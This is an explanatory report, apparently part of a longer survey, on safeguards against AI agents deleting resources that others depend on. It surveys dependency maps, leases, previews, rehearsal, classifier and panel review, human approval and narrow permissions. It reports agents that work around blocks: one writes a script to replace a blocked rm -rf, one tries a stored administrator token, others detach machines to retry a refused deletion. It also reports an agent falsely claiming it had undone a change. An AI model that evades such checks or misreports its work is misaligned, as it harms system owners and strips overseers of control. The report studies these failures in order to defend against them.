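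A label, which some cloud providers call a tag, is a short text attached to a resource, such as `owner=payments` or `env=production`. Labels can give an agent facts that would otherwise be unavailable. They usually come back whenever the agent lists or inspects the resource, so it may learn these facts without looking for them. But people forget to write labels, and existing ones go out of date when teams change their names. If someone turns a trial server into a live one and leaves `env=staging` in place, the label is worse than none because it gives agents false information.

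A service catalogue is a central list of an organisation's services that shows which team is responsible for each one, how to contact that team, and often what the service relies on. It has room for facts that don't fit on a label, such as "finance reads this at month end". An agent can use it to find facts that would otherwise be unavailable, but only if it knows the catalogue exists and queries it. The entries also go out of date unless someone maintains them.

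Dependency maps come from observing the system. A service mesh is software that relays calls between services and counts them. Tracing gives each request an identifier so that engineers can reconstruct its path. Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, built a map from a mesh's counters, which by default cover the last five minutes.

Such a map can reveal dependents that nobody has written down. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that calls a processing service only for certain requests. Nobody had registered this dependency, but it appeared in the traces. However, a map misses anything that was inactive while the system was collecting data. A job that runs for ten minutes every 30 days has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of overlapping a randomly chosen five-minute window.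 A window of several weeks would catch the job, but would also list callers that no longer exist. A map can also miss a program that reads a shared disk directly, because the program may make no call for the mesh to count.

An agent can learn from an infrastructure state file, such as Terraform's, why a volume exists and what else belongs to the same project. This information may not be recorded anywhere else. The file leaves out anything created by hand, and it can be old or missing, as at DataTalks.Club. An agent that relies on the file needs to check the file's date and compare its contents with the live account.

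### Tracing a volume to its users

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete unused storage, and the agent finds a volume called `vol-41`. To learn who would notice if the volume disappeared, the agent has to combine several records. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (Kuvshinova and Jin, 2026) describes a graph that would provide much of this information. It connects the parts of a cluster with six types of link, including "mounts", "owns" and "calls".

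| Question | Where the agent looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is attached to the volume? | Cloud API, then the "mounts" links | The program `report-store-0` |
| Which service is that part of? | "Owns" links | `report-store` |
| Which services use it? | "Calls" links | `billing` and `dashboard` |
| Who is responsible for them? | Labels and the service catalogue | The finance systems team and the web team |
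| Is any of them live? | Environment labels and request counts | Yes, `billing` is in production and handles 40 requests a minute |

After a few queries that take seconds, the agent has good reason to leave the volume alone. The "owns" link could have misled it, because in Kubernetes this link connects an object to the object that manages it, not to a team. The agent has to get the team from another record. *Causely* (Dalal, Sara and colleagues, 2026), a study by a company that sells this kind of map, also treats ownership as a separate step. The software works out what a failure affects and then matches the result to ownership records.

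If `billing` has no owner label and no catalogue entry, the agent's search will not identify anyone to ask, but the agent will still know that the volume is in use.

The outcome is worse if the volume belongs to a job that writes invoices on the first of each month. On the 14th, nothing is attached to the volume and the map shows no callers. Both results are correct, but together they make the volume look abandoned. An up-to-date state file would list it as part of the invoicing project. If the agent's copy predates the project, or it has no state file, it has no sign that anyone needs the volume.

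An agent can easily mistake "no owner recorded" for "no owner". A query tool could make this less likely by reporting "no callers in the last five minutes, earlier traffic unknown" instead of an empty list. The agent could then ask the person who requested the clean-up, or announce the planned deletion and wait until after the first of the month before carrying it out.

### Testing agents with and without a map

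Shaikh ran the clearest comparison of models with and without knowledge of a service's surroundings. In a simulated hospital's cluster, a security scanner flagged a risky setting and a model wrote a correction. The standard correction can pass the scan and still do damage. For example, blocking all outgoing traffic from a service also blocks the calls it needs to make. In half of the trials, the prompt included the service's callers, its ports and the names of the credentials it reads.

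On 25 flagged settings whose correction was supposed to depend on local facts, four models were right in 11 of 99 trials without the extra context and in 78 of 100 with it. On six settings that needed no local facts, they were right in 23 of 24 trials either way, so a longer prompt did not help by itself.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the experiment's design. Most of the 25 corrections needed a value that existed only in the cluster, and the models had a single turn and no tools, so without the context they could only guess. The experiment shows the benefit of supplying a fact the models couldn't get, but not whether an agent with access to the cluster would have looked it up. The scoring program also inspected the corrections without applying them. Shaikh works for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software.

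The extra context did harm in one class, the two of the 25 settings that could be corrected from the scanner's text alone. The models got these right in all eight trials without the context but in only five of eight with it. The added context included the identifier of the program version then running, and three of the four models changed a service to use it, which would have cut off two other services. Excluding these two settings, the models were right in 3 of 91 trials without the context and 73 of 92 with it.

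Jha, Arora and colleagues studied agents that could already query a system's dependency graph, logs and recent changes. They tested the agents on 35 scenarios from ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to find the cause of a simulated IT failure. The agents often failed to follow the links from the symptom to its cause. When they didn't find the cause, they had usually never fetched the evidence they needed. They rarely ignored evidence they had fetched.

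The team then had an ordinary program do the search instead of the model. The program went through the graph and fetched the records for each component, and the model only judged them. The score for naming the right component in at least two of three runs rose from 8.6 to 86.1 out of 100 with GPT-5.1, and from 74.3 to 92.1 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both versions had access to the graph, so the improvement came from ensuring that it was used. A company could apply this to deletions by having the harness run the whole volume search and add the result to the agent's context.

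Written instructions to search the way the program does did not work reliably. Gemini 3 Flash found the cause in one of three runs in 71.4% of scenarios, but never in more than one. If the runs were independent, it should have succeeded at least twice in about 27% of scenarios, so some runs may have failed for technical reasons. The comparison with the program still suggests that a longer prompt is unlikely to solve the problem.

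Other evidence for maps is weaker. Dalal and colleagues report that access to their product raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 100% and cut tool calls by 78%. But one of the product's queries returns likely root causes, so the agents were given something close to the answer as well as facts about the system. The agents' behavior without the product when nothing was wrong is more relevant to deletions. All four configurations took longer to examine the healthy system than the faulty one, and Claude Code averaged 348 seconds per question. An agent trying to establish that nobody uses a volume has the same difficulty, because it can't conclude from any one finding that it has looked far enough.

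Kuvshinova and Jin found that most of their system's gains came from hints in the prompt about the particular scenarios being tested. The system scored 0.95 on 19 ITBench scenarios, compared with 0.68 for an earlier version, but its score fell to 0.70 without the hints. *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (2026) found no benefit from a real map of which services shared a machine, even when the faulty service had stopped reporting. It tested small trained models, though, and a language model may use a map differently.

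These experiments are mostly about diagnosis and repair. None compared how agents handle a deletion request with and without a map of dependents, so the results apply to the storage clean-up only by analogy.

### Instructions loaded at the start of a session

Many programming agents read a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` when they start work on a project. A team can use it to state that the reporting server belongs to another department, or that `test` holds real orders. The harness loads the file automatically, so agents get this information even if they would not have looked for it. The file can also supply facts that exist nowhere else. However, it can be out of date, as in the near miss with the eight-day-old notes.

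In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Files generated by a model lowered it slightly and raised costs by more than 20%. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), other controlled studies have found mixed effects on success and cost.

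The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the right code faster. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only requirements the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

By that standard, a line about who owns a server belongs in the file, because reading the code would not reveal it. The experiment found that files rarely improve success, but it measured success by whether the agents' code passed tests. It could not have detected a deletion that such a line prevented, so it provides little evidence about whether files prevent accidents.

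### Records that tell agents about each other

An agent with records of people and services still doesn't know what another agent is doing at the same moment. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on one Kubernetes cluster where several services were running a faulty version of their program. One agent had to find and repair the faulty services. The other had to prepare a small trial copy of one of them, called a canary, that would later take some of the live traffic.

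1. The repair agent listed the services, before the canary existed.
2. The second agent read which version its service was running, which was still the faulty one.
3. It created the canary from that version.
4. About two seconds later, the repair agent fixed the services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary ended up with the faulty version. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented this, because the agents never changed the same object. The repair agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it outside its task.

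Databases deal with such conflicts through locks, which make others wait, or by discarding and repeating work that relied on outdated information. Both methods cause much longer delays for agents, which take minutes where a database takes milliseconds. In ten workloads designed to cause conflicts, Lyu and colleagues found that agents using locks were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another, and that repeating work made agents slower and used 1.83 times as much text. Agents with no coordination got the right result in 13% of trials.

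An alternative, CoAgent, records what each agent has read and notifies it if another agent changes that information. The agent then decides whether its plan is still valid and repairs the affected steps. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work in turn, and its correctness was within 5% of that approach's. Notifications help with facts that an agent could look up again but doesn't. The agent must still judge whether a notification is relevant, and in 5% of trials an inexpensive model misjudged this.

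A lease is a time-limited reservation that records who is using a resource and until when. A new agent can read it to learn about a task it could not otherwise know about. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which a new task needs something that an existing task is already using, and the agent might end the existing task instead of reporting the conflict. For *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 new cases of the same general kinds and gave them to two very small models.

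| Protection | Runs in which the model displaced the existing task |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| Prompt asking the model to preserve existing tasks | 73.3% |
| Lock that did not record an owner | 87.5% |
| Leases that the system enforced | 0% |

The lock changed nothing because it controlled only when the model could act, and then allowed the same destructive action. With enforced leases, the system blocked the action and often offered an alternative, such as a different file or port. The models completed the new task without harming the old one in 91.7% of runs, so they did not avoid harm mainly by doing nothing.

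The 0% shows that the barrier worked in this test, but not that the models understood or respected the leases. Because leases are enforced, they can stop an agent that knows about another task and disregards it. But when a healthy task missed its renewal, its lease expired, and Zhu and colleagues' system let another task destroy it. An expired lease, like an empty list of callers, does not prove that nobody is using the resource.

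### Facts that get buried or ignored

One objection to giving agents more context is that it can make the important fact harder to find. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists losing track of the task over longer contexts among language models' known weaknesses. Agents that investigate large systems also have to summarise what they find before they know which parts will matter. When Jha, Arora and colleagues rearranged investigations to run from symptom to cause, without adding any information, consistent success improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model.

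This is a good argument against putting an inventory of the whole cluster into the prompt, but a weak one against adding a few relevant lines. The instruction files written by developers averaged 641 words, and their length did not significantly affect success. The failure-diagnosis system described in *KRCA* (2026) kept many irrelevant services out of its search by following individual calls instead of whole services. For `vol-41`, the agent needs the five answers and their dates, preferably just before it deletes anything.

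The other objection is that agents may read a fact and act as if they hadn't. In the benchmark of vague operations requests, mentioning a shared or production system hardly changed what agents did, and the request to preserve existing tasks had only a modest effect on the two small models. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a user who told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a settings file, the system failed to start, and the agent falsely claimed to have reversed the change. It also added a software library without checking that the live environment could run it, which caused a crash. Better records might have helped with the library, but the agent had already been told not to modify existing code.

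Agents in the ITBench and `AGENTS.md` experiments, however, mostly used the information they were given. The difference may be that those facts helped them finish the task, whereas "this is production" or "someone else is using this" is a reason to do less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and there are exceptions, such as the tests by Qu and colleagues, in which written boundaries worked well for Claude Code. If this explanation is right, dependency maps will do more to improve repairs than to prevent deletions, and a company that tells an agent who the owner is will still need something to block the deletion until the owner replies.

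## Checking before an irreversible action

A company can put checks between an agent's decision to delete something and the command that deletes it. Some checks gather facts about the target, while others block the command until a condition is met or a reviewer approves.

A user tells an agent, "The load test is over, please delete the staging volume." The volume is named `stage-data` and labeled `env=staging`. Two months ago, during an outage, an engineer connected a production service called `invoices` to this volume and never moved it back. The user doesn't know this. The agent has permission to delete the volume, and doing so would also delete its backups.

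Whether the cloud provider's records list `invoices` depends on how the engineer connected it to the volume. They list it if it attaches to the volume directly. If it reads the files through a file server in staging, they list only the file server.

### Reading back the target

In a read-back, the agent or its harness queries the live system about an object just before changing it, instead of relying on the request, old notes or earlier output. For the volume, this takes five steps:

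1. Find the unique identifier behind the name, and confirm that only one volume matches.
2. Read the volume's labels and the account it belongs to.
3. List the machines attached to it, the service each one runs, and whether that service is live.
4. Look up who owns those services.
5. Compare the answers with the request, and stop if they don't fit.

If `invoices` attaches directly to the volume, step 3 reveals a production service on a volume labelled as staging, which stops the deletion. An agent that finished at step 2 would have taken the label as confirmation. If `invoices` connects through the file server instead, step 3 shows only one staging machine, which seems to match the label. The file server's connection log would show `invoices`, but someone has to think to read it.

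Step 5 is better left to the harness, because an agent can run a lookup and still go ahead when the result doesn't match, as GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of substitute machines showed. A harness rule that stops the action on any mismatch doesn't depend on how the model interprets the result.

Claude Code has a small check of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software that approves commands receives the repository's current git status before the agent runs anything that could discard uncommitted work, so the agent doesn't have to request it. A harness could similarly fetch the list of attached machines before the agent deletes any storage volume.

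### Previews

A preview is a good protection against changing more than the agent intended, because it lists the changes a command would make without making them. For example, `terraform plan` reads both the Terraform configuration and the live resources recorded in the state file. If the agent removes `stage-data` from the configuration, the plan shows one resource to destroy.

A company can also save a plan and later apply exactly that plan. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was created.

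However, a plan covers only the resources in its own state file. If the production team keeps `invoices` in a separate Terraform project, the plan for staging will show only one deletion, however the service connects. The plan also lists the volume without its contents, so it can't show that a program read the files this morning. It may leave out what the provider deletes along with the resource, such as backups. A plan made from a wrong state file will also be wrong, as Grigorev's first plan was.

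Many command-line tools have a similar "dry run" option, but it often tests only whether the system would accept the request. Such a test would not flag the deletion of `stage-data`, because that is a valid request. An agent that calls a provider's API directly, as the one at PocketOS did, may get no preview.

### Rehearsal on a copy

An agent can rehearse a command by running it on a replica of the target system to find out what breaks. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a system that rehearses recovery from cyberattacks. It takes snapshots of the affected components, sets them up in a private cloud, and runs candidate recovery actions there. It also uses the replica to work out which components depend on each other.

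A replica can also be a computer model. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a continuously updated model of a data centre's machines, power and cooling. Before moving work between racks, an agent could use the model to check whether the move would overload a cooling circuit. A list of the resources the move would change would not show this.

For the volume, whether a rehearsal exposes the problem depends on what the company copies. A replica of staging doesn't contain `invoices`, so deleting the copied volume breaks nothing important. Atlassian's trial in staging had the same weakness. A replica that included production would expose the problem even with the file server in between, as long as the rehearsal made `invoices` read a file. A full rehearsal is therefore one of the few checks that can reveal a dependent nobody has recorded, but it is expensive and requires copying production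 data.

On a single machine, rehearsal is cheap enough to use for every command. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that works this way:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records file changes, attempted connections and output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically about 1 kilobyte.
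4. A separate model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

On 102 tasks with concealed damage, harm fell from 71.6% of runs without approval to 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the migration tool also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

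### Predicting effects instead of observing them

If nobody can build a replica, an agent can try to predict a command's effects with a model. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent plans a whole series of tool calls this way. A "world model" trained to imitate an environment's responses simulates each call, and the agent calls the real tools only after choosing a plan.

Wu and colleagues directly compared predicting a command's effects with observing them. For the prediction, they asked the approving model to work from the command and the files it refers to.

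| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented slightly more harm than observation, but it also blocked three out of five harmless commands, a rate few developers would accept. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approving model uncertain, so the model blocks the command to be safe.

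Neither method would have saved the invoices. A model can predict that deleting a volume destroys its files, but it can't predict that `invoices` reads them unless it is given that fact. Caper can't rehearse the deletion because the request goes to the cloud provider and takes effect outside the container, where restoring a snapshot can't undo it. With the network off, the report would show an attempted connection to the provider but not the service that depends on the volume. The strongest results for rehearsal therefore concern local files.

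The checkers that need the least computation read only the command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that parses a shell command and scores it by type, by the files it touches and by known dangerous patterns. The program allows or denies the clear cases and sends the rest to a model. It takes 2.32 milliseconds on average and blocks 0.91% of harmless commands. The published scores imply that it catches about three-quarters of dangerous commands.

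This checker receives neither the user's request nor the conversation, so it cannot distinguish deleting `stage-data` from deleting any other volume. In tests by Wu and colleagues, harm still occurred in 69.6% of the tasks with concealed damage, almost as many as with no approval. The checker could still help pick out commands that need a slower check.

### Preconditions

A precondition closes the gap between checking and acting by making the test part of the command. The system gives each resource a version number that increases with every change. For example, an agent reads a volume at version 17, carries out its other checks, and then sends "delete this volume if it is still at version 17". The system checks the version and deletes the volume in a single step, or rejects the command if the version has changed. Kubernetes accepts conditions like this on deletions. Where an API has no such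 option, a harness can only read the resource again just before acting, which shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

A version number wouldn't protect `invoices`, because the engineer connected it two months ago and nothing has changed since the agent looked. A version number would help in a different case, where someone connected `invoices` overnight while the deletion was waiting for approval.

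A stronger condition tests the fact itself, such as "delete only if no machine is attached". This would stop the deletion if `invoices` attaches directly, and some cloud providers enforce this rule for every caller. But the agent may then detach the machines and try again. Agents in other tests similarly treated a refusal as a fault to fix. If `invoices` connects through the file server, the agent only has to detach that one staging machine, which looks like an ordinary part of the clean-up.

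Approvals also need conditions, or an agent could get one for a harmless action and use it for a different one. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for power-grid control rooms, tested on a model of the Greek transmission network. The assistant ties a person's approval to one tool and one exact set of inputs, and refuses any reuse. On a cloud account, this would prevent an approval for `stage-data` from covering a second volume.

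### Asking the user

Agents often guess at facts that no system records when they could ask the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to somebody else, and the user could have named the right one in a few seconds.

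When an agent checks with the user before an irreversible action, the wording of its question largely determines whether asking helps. If the agent asks "Shall I delete `stage-data`?", the user will say yes, having just requested the deletion. The user will probably answer differently if the agent asks "`stage-data` also serves `invoices` in production. Who looks after that?" The agent can ask this second question only if it has already done the read-back.

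The person who gives an instruction often doesn't know what depends on the target. With the file server in between, the agent has nothing to report, and the user believes the volume holds only test data. The engineer who made the connection knows this is wrong, and the people who run the file server may know too.

Ji and colleagues found that the harness affects how often agents ask questions, but asking more did not reliably prevent damage. A company could instead require agents to ask in specific cases, such as when two objects match a name, a label contradicts the list of attached machines, or the owner is missing. Agents would then not have to notice their own uncertainty.

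### Review by several models

Another model can review a change before the agent makes it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes using a panel of models. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a database's disks below 80% full and finds a backup volume at 95%, with a directory called `/backups/active/`. The agent takes "active" to mean backups that are still being written and deletes the contents, which were the only copies anyone could use to restore the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission, so ordinary access rules allow it.

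Under their system, the agent can't run such a command itself. It submits a description of the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what it read. The system scores the danger on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = 1 − (1 − R_base) × (1 − ηU), where R_base = max(B × P, γI, λD)

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege needed, I the irreversibility, D the sensitivity of the data, and U the uncertainty, which rises when the evidence is thin or old. The company sets the constants γ, λ and η. Because the formula takes a maximum, an irreversible action scores high even if its blast radius seems tiny. If γ is 0.9, permanently deleting a volume (I = 1) scores at least 0.9. If U is 0.6 and η is 0.5, the uncertainty raises that minimum to 0.93.

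A higher score brings more reviewers, from two to seven in the tests. They use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup specialist. Each works in isolation from a read-only copy of the system's state. The system carries out the change only if

Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ(R)

where the sum covers the reviewers who approve. The weight wᵢ reflects a reviewer's authority on the subject, and cᵢ is its confidence, which the system adjusts by the reviewer's past accuracy. The threshold τ rises with the danger. A rejection normally just adds nothing to the sum, but a confident rejection from a critical role is a veto. Suppose four reviewers of weight 1 approve with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their total of 3.2 passes a threshold of 3, yet the change still fails if the backup specialist rejects it with enough confidence.

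Reviewers also can't sit on the same panel if their mistakes have coincided too often. Each vote applies to one exact change, one body of evidence and one state of the system, so an approval lapses when the state changes.

He and Yu wrote 500 synthetic scenarios and used 100 to tune the system. Of the other 400, 250 were safe and 120 unsafe, and they ran each of these five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
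|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is two wrong approvals in 600 trials. The fall from 18.5% is less impressive than it looks because the 18.5% comes from an agent checking its own work. He and Yu did not test one independent reviewer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a panel. The copies in the third row were all of a small, fast model, whose weaker judgement may partly explain their poor result. Specialised roles mattered. When every reviewer had a generic role, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones.

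### When the reviewers share a blind spot

He and Yu also simulated reviewers who tend to make the same mistakes. They resampled the recorded votes with an increasing correlation ρ between the reviewers' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the reviewers always fail together.

| ρ | Mixed panel approves unsafe changes | Copies of one model do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
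| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

In the main test, real copies of one model approved 21.0% of unsafe changes, the same as in the simulation with complete correlation. This suggests that the copies nearly always failed together, so the extra copies added cost but very little protection.

The simulation leaves out another kind of blind spot that reviewers can share. They all receive information that the same system collected in advance, and they cannot look anything up because their containers have no network. A database or backup specialist has good reason to object if that information lists `invoices` as attached to `stage-data`. But if it lists only the file server, even seven excellent models from seven companies will probably all approve, because they are all reading the same incomplete list.

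The scenarios don't test this, because He and Yu labelled each one safe or unsafe using facts the scenario contained. They also wrote 40 scenarios that deliberately leave out information a reviewer would need, but excluded these from the main results. The uncertainty score U is meant to cover missing information, and it does if the system can tell that something is missing, but a list with one machine on it looks complete even when other machines have been left off.

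### Human approval

Most harnesses can ask a person to approve each risky command. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests, and described the result as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading. It later gave a figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming task and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

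The testers were working in someone else's trial environment, so they had nothing of their own at risk and didn't know the system. An engineer who runs `invoices` might do much better. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and people who miss those are unlikely to catch a command to delete a volume named `stage-data`, where the danger depends on a fact the request doesn't mention.

How carefully users review an approval request may depend on what it shows. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read them. One request that lists the target, its environment and its dependents could be more useful than many that show only a command.

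### Claude Code's automatic mode

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Almost everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged.

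The classifier judges what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The classifier's standard rules block mass deletions of cloud storage and changes to shared resources or jobs that the agent did not create. When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over, or the program stops if nobody is there.

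| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something as consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

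The volume is a hard case for this design. The user identified the volume and asked for its deletion, so the consent is real. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the output of those commands because it may contain planted instructions, and removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier. Including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But if the agent listed the attached machines and overlooked `invoices`, the classifier would receive the command and not the list. The git status that Anthropic later added is one way around this limit, because the harness fetches it and passes it directly to the classifier.

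Giving the classifier more information about its surroundings seems to help. Anthropic mainly did this after the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberate, so the figures are weak evidence about honest mistakes.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and had queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs.

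Independent tests are less favourable. Wu and colleagues found that 62.7% of their tasks with concealed damage ended in harm under auto mode, though they used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's model, so this isn't quite the product that customers use. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with an unclear scope. According to besthub.dev's summary of that study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were file edits that never reached the classifier. Exempting edits is reasonable for source code under version control, but riskier for a settings file that another program automatically applies to a shared system.

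Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through if Claude doesn't know enough about the user's environment, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### Costs and false alarms

Automated checks take little time. He and Yu's panel takes between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds for a typical change, depending on how dangerous the change is. Caper's approving model typically takes 3.2 seconds, and the rehearsal adds about half a second if the command goes ahead. Neither delay matters much before an agent deletes a volume, though either could add up over thousands of routine commands. Human approval is slower. He and Yu assume a typical wait of 12 minutes, but they did not measure it.

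False alarms are a bigger problem, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one proposed change in 1,000 is unsafe. In 100,000 changes, the mixed panel would stop nearly all of the 100 unsafe ones but also reject about 3,100 safe ones, or 31 false alarms for every unsafe change stopped. A person reviewing the rejections would soon learn that nearly all of them are mistaken, and approval fatigue would return. With auto mode's published rates, there would be about five false alarms for every unsafe change stopped, but 17 of the 100 unsafe changes would get through.

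Stricter settings can make a checker block more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) tested a checking system on 50 legitimate actions. The system blocked none of them in its normal configuration and 18 in its strictest one. Fourteen of the blocks came from a classifier trained to recognise malicious text, which misclassified ordinary actions as attacks. The other four came from a reviewing model that had too little information about what the agent was doing. Missing context can therefore lead a checker to block safe actions as well as approve dangerous ones.

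A blocked agent may also look for a way around the block. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with an enforced gate that refuses destructive operations. Without the gate, and with a neutral instructions file, agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. In one run with the gate, however, an agent using a DeepSeek model tried a destructive request seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked every attempt because it refused the operation whichever credential the agent used.

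## Undo, separation and narrower permissions

Separation and narrower permissions limit what an agent can reach, and undo limits how long its mistakes last. An agent without production credentials can't delete a production database, even if it badly misreads a request and nobody has given it the fact it's missing.

### Keeping production out of reach

The strongest separation is to put production and staging in different cloud accounts and give the agent credentials only for staging. The production keys also have to stay off the machine where the agent works, because the agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect to Railway through a service where the user signs in with a browser and picks the projects the agent may manage. The service's tokens expire quickly and aren't kept on disk.

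A company can also issue narrower tokens within one account, such as Railway's project tokens. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* describes permissions that each cover one type of resource and one action, such as reading account details. Qovery (2026), a cloud application platform, introduced tokens that list individual actions. Under its older roles, a token that could modify an environment could often delete it too.

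Blocking particular commands is a weaker protection than removing access. In his interview with Rootly, Grigorev retells a social media post about a Codex agent that could not run `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a folder, so it wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but agents in several experiments worked around refusals in similar ways. Grigorev concludes that an agent working in development should have no way to reach production.

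Agents also need to be separated from each other. If each agent runs under its own account, a list of processes shows which agent started each one, and the operating system can stop an agent from ending processes it didn't start. A container with its own process space provides stronger separation, because even a command to end every process reaches only those inside the container. This separation would have kept the Mythos 5 agents that shared a directory from killing each other's processes.

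Separate identities make undo safer too. *ACRFence* (2026) lists problems that users reported with agent frameworks, including an undo in Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

### Deletion protection, delays and backups

Deletion protection is a setting that blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev turned it on for his AWS database and added a similar rule in Terraform. Deletion protection works best when the agent's account lacks permission to change the setting.

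Delayed deletion hides or disconnects a resource but keeps the data for a fixed time. Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. That would have been enough for PocketOS, whose customers noticed the loss the next morning. But 48 hours would not save the volume used by a monthly invoicing job, because if it were deleted on the 14th, nobody would miss it until the first of the next month. A five-week delay would cover that job, but would mean paying for five more weeks of storage.

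Delays can also confuse whoever checks the result. A Railway customer complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the system reported a successful deletion but still listed the volume. Railway replied that the deletion had worked but the 48-hour delay had not ended. An agent that saw the same listing might decide the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful method.

A backup is independent if deleting the original leaves it intact. The automatic snapshots at DataTalks.Club and the volume backups at PocketOS were not independent. Grigorev now runs a nightly job that exports the latest backup as files, outside both the database and the Terraform state. He uses a script to turn the files back into a working database for experiments on his own computer, so each experiment also tests the backup. He could still lose up to a day of data. An agent with broad rights in his AWS account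 might also be able to delete the exports, so the safest place for them is an account the agent can't use.

### Reversing an agent's changes

Restoring a backup discards everyone's recent work. A more precise system records what the agent did and reverses only that. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal of this kind in *GoEX*. They argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than they can judge proposed code, so the software can act first if it can undo the action.

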